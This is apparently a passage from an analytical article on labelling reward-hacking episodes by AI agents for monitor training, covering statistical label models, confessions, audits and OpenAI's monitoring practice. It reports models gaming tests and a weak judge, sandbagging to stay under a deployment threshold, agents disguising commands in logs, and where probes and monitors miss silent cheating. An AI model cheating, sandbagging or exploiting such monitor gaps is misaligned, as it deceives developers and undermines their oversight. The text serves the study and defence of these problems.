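The last column shows why a majority vote wastes information. In the second and third rows, two of the three sources flag the episode, but the chance of cheating is 95% in one and 68% in the other. When only the outcome check has flagged an episode, a second flag from even the weak trace label raises the chance of cheating from 10% to 68%. Similarly, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that developers using language-model judges usually did better when they used a small set of correct labels to calibrate every judge than when they used it to pick out the most accurate ones.

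### When two sources miss the same episodes

Now suppose the developer trained the probe on trace labels, so that it responds to the model planning in words. The model states its plan in half of the 2,000 cheating episodes. The probe and the trace label each flag 95% of those, and 5% of everything else, including the 1,000 silent cheats. The trace label still has a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 5%. The probe now has the same rates and misses mostly the same episodes.

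| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes with cheating | 20% | 10% |
| Recall of the probe | 50% | 95% |
| Recall of the trace label | 50% | 95% |
| Recall of the outcome check | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate of the outcome check | 10% | 18% |

The calculation counts only the episodes with a stated plan as cheating. The outcome check is the only source that catches cheating without a stated plan, and it appears less accurate because those catches count as false alarms. In this example, 1,446 episodes were flagged by the outcome check alone. Their estimated chance of cheating is about 0.1%, but the model cheated in half of them.

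The error can't be detected from the fit, because the wrong estimates reproduce all eight counts exactly. Adding a fourth source gives 15 independent numbers for nine unknowns, which leaves six to test the assumption. But if the fourth source also depended on the stated plan, the wrong estimates would still fit perfectly.

Even where a fourth source makes the problem detectable, the usual checks are poor at locating it. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients, with 1,000 simulations for each of 504 combinations of settings. The checks detected a problem in 65–74% of the datasets, but identified the right pair of tests only 10–12% of the time. In 50–65% of cases, they pointed to the other two tests. As in the invented example,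 the estimates typically made the two related tests look too sensitive (by a median of 9 percentage points and sometimes by 40) and the disease too rare.

A developer therefore has to consider how the sources work to judge whether their errors are likely to be related. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of an infection in sheep and goats, does this for two blood tests that measure the same biological process. It allows the two tests' errors to be related, but treats them as independent of the errors of tests that look for the bacterium itself. A trace label and a probe trained on trace labels are like the two blood tests, while hidden tests are more like the tests for the bacterium.

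Repeated verdicts from one judge aren't independent sources either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that a language model's repeated verdicts on the same item were strongly correlated, for every model and prompt tested. If the correlation is 0.8, five verdicts carry about as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or 1.2, independent ones. The study adds a parameter for this correlation to the kind of statistical model that Dawid and Skene used. Without this parameter, the estimates were overconfident and systematically wrong.

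### The model's own account as a source

The hardest label source to classify is the model's own account of what it did, given when someone asks afterwards. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report its own misbehaviour.

After the model answers, a system message prompts it for a "confession". The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and the score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for the admission.

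Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect honest confessions to earn more reward than false ones. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding task and a 50% chance of fooling its scorer, so cheating has the higher expected reward. Denying the cheating in its confession might also fool the judge half the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and the judge can easily check. If the judge accepts honest admissions more than half the time, the model gets more reward on average by admitting the cheating.

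In one experiment, OpenAI used the same weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whatever their length, and the judge caught fewer and fewer of the bad answers. The confessions became more accurate during the same training, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

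Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reports an average false-negative probability of 4.4%, where a false negative means that the model broke an instruction and then did not confess. This is a share of all episodes, including those without misbehaviour. If the model misbehaved in half of all episodes, it would have left 8.8% of its misbehaviour unconfessed.

These figures measure whether the model admits breaking an instruction, not whether it admits why. OpenAI reports that almost all the misses happened because the model was confused by an ambiguous instruction or hadn't noticed its mistake. An intent label should count most of those episodes as honest anyway. If a developer took every confession as evidence of intent, confessions to honest mistakes would be false alarms. Even in the published confession about the word counts, the model wrote that it had tried and failed,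 although it had also labelled its sentences with false numbers.

The gap is clearer in the sandbagging test, where the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Confessions on this test seemed to get worse with training, but Barak and colleagues read them and found that most of the apparent misses were borderline. In these cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it was trying to stay under the limit. The argument that honesty is rewarded may be weaker for motives, since a judge can check the file for a hard-coded answer but can't similarly check why the model wrote it.

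It is still unclear whether confessions fail on the same episodes as the chain of thought. Barak and colleagues point out that the confessing model has the same weights as the model that acted and can draw on all its earlier reasoning, written or not. They see this as an advantage because it may give the model better access to what it did. But a misleading chain of thought can also influence the confession, so a confession is an independent label only if it would have been the same without the written reasoning.

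There is some evidence that confessions and the chain of thought differ. Confessions still worked when the model had answered without any chain of thought. Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to monitors in the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*. Monitors did worse with a confession than with the chain of thought in many cases, but confessions improved their scores in some. Barak and colleagues call this comparison an initial attempt. Many of the tests check whether a hint influenced an answer, which the confessions weren't trained to report.

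Neither post reports how often the trace label and the confession miss the same cheating, which a developer would need to know. Suppose a developer has 400 episodes where the design of the task makes the cheating certain, the trace label misses half, and the confession misses 10%. If the errors are independent, both should miss about 20 episodes. If the confession fails only when the chain of thought doesn't reveal the cheating, both will miss 40. The developer could also delete the chain of thought before asking for the confession and see how many confessions change.

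### A labelling procedure

The procedure below is a proposal based on these results and those on the separate label sources, and it has not been tested as a whole. The first step is to store each source's label separately, because a developer who keeps only a combined label can't correct it when one source turns out to be unreliable.

| What to record | Possible entries | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
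| Final files, as read by a judge | Shortcut or none | The act |
| Hidden tests | Passes and failures | The result |
| Task and prompt | Whether an honest pass is possible; whether the prompt allows shortcuts | Whether the act has an innocent explanation |
| Reruns with full marks guaranteed | Shortcut rates with and without the incentive | The motive, if the rates are far apart |
| Probe | Score, and the labels used to train it | Depends on those labels |
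| Chain of thought | Plans the shortcut, rejects it or doesn't mention it | The motive, if it states a plan |
| Confession | Admits the act, admits the motive or denies both | The act, and sometimes the motive |

The developer should also note the model version and which of these sources have ever affected its reward.

An episode is labelled "cheating" if there is evidence of both a shortcut and a motive. Evidence of motive could come from a stated plan that the agent carried out, or from reruns in which nearly all the shortcuts disappear when the agent is guaranteed full marks. It is also hard to find an innocent explanation if the agent was told to stop and report a flawed test but got past the test anyway. The label "honest" requires evidence too, such as files without a shortcut and a program that passes the hidden tests. A chain of thought that doesn't mention cheating never counts as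 evidence of honesty.

All other episodes stay undecided. The program with the leap-year error is one of them, because nothing in its files shows whether the error was deliberate. If the developer can trust the estimated probabilities, they can use them to shrink this group. With cut-offs at 10% and 90%, the first invented example leaves 640 of the 10,000 episodes undecided, and 260 of those involve cheating. The developer can leave undecided episodes out of the monitor's training data, but shouldn't leave them all out of its test set. They are likely to include many silent cheats, and a monitor tested only on clear cases would look better than it is.

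Human auditors should look first at episodes where the sources disagree, especially those that only the outcome check flags. In the example with related errors, auditing 100 of these would turn up about 50 cases of cheating where the estimates predicted none. Auditors also need a random sample of the episodes where the sources agree. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that a common measure of disagreement is zero whenever a panel of judges is unanimous, even if the panel is wrong. In a random sample of 300 episodes that all three sources clear, auditors would find about one case of cheating if the sources' errors are independent and about eight if they are related as in the example.

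*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends choosing the audited episodes at random with known probabilities. Suppose auditors check one in 10 episodes where the label sources disagree and one in 50 where they agree. Each case of cheating found among the disagreements then counts as 10 in the estimate for the whole dataset, and each case found among the agreements counts as 50. The audit has to be repeated for each new agent.

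Auditors make mistakes too. Suppose 20% of episodes involve cheating, a judge catches 90% of it, and auditors catch 80%. Both wrongly flag 5% of the honest episodes, and their errors are independent. Measured against the auditors' verdicts, the judge would seem to catch only 73% of the cheating. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for this if the human error rates are known, but the correction again assumes independent errors. Auditors who read the chain of thought first will tend to make the same mistakes as the trace label, so they should record a verdict from the files, tests and reruns before they read any reasoning.

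The developer can reserve one source for evaluation by setting aside some tasks and using their reruns only to test the finished monitor. Those results shouldn't influence any label, threshold or reward. The developer also shouldn't penalise the agent for what it confesses, because that removes its incentive to be honest.

### Labels from evidence the monitor never sees

A label can draw on evidence that won't be available when the monitor is in use. Doctors can use biopsy results to train a program that reads only scans. In the same way, a developer can use hidden tests and reruns to label an episode, then train a monitor that receives only the agent's actions or activations. The monitor has to learn whatever signs of cheating appear in those actions or activations.

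Better labels can't add information that is missing from the monitor's input. If 100 episodes have identical inputs and 30 of them involve cheating, the best score the monitor can give each one is 0.3. The developer might then give the monitor access to activations or accept that someone has to investigate those cases.

### What OpenAI says it does

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI says it is still working towards safety cases. One rule is that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitoring. In May, after discovering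 that some graders had seen chains of thought, OpenAI said it still aimed to avoid this.

The guidelines also recommend adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment, which is closer to labelling attempts than labelling successful cheating. They recommend storing transcripts where nobody can alter them. The labelling procedure needs this too, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident had disguised the commands in their logs.

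OpenAI hides the chain of thought from graders but lets monitors read it. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a monitoring system that OpenAI presented in October. Activation probes screen most activity, and a language model reviews what they flag and reads the agent's reasoning. An investigating agent then examines the suspicious cases and can run code to check the evidence. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear, much like the audit of unanimous episodes. If the probes missed 100 similar incidents, the reviewer would see about five. Activity from frontier training runs skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer.

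Neither news report describes how OpenAI labels intent. The rule about graders restricts what a grader reads but doesn't cover where its training labels came from. A grader that sees only the final files would comply even if a developer had trained it on labels based on reasoning traces. Such a grader could still miss the kinds of cheating that don't show up in models' reasoning.
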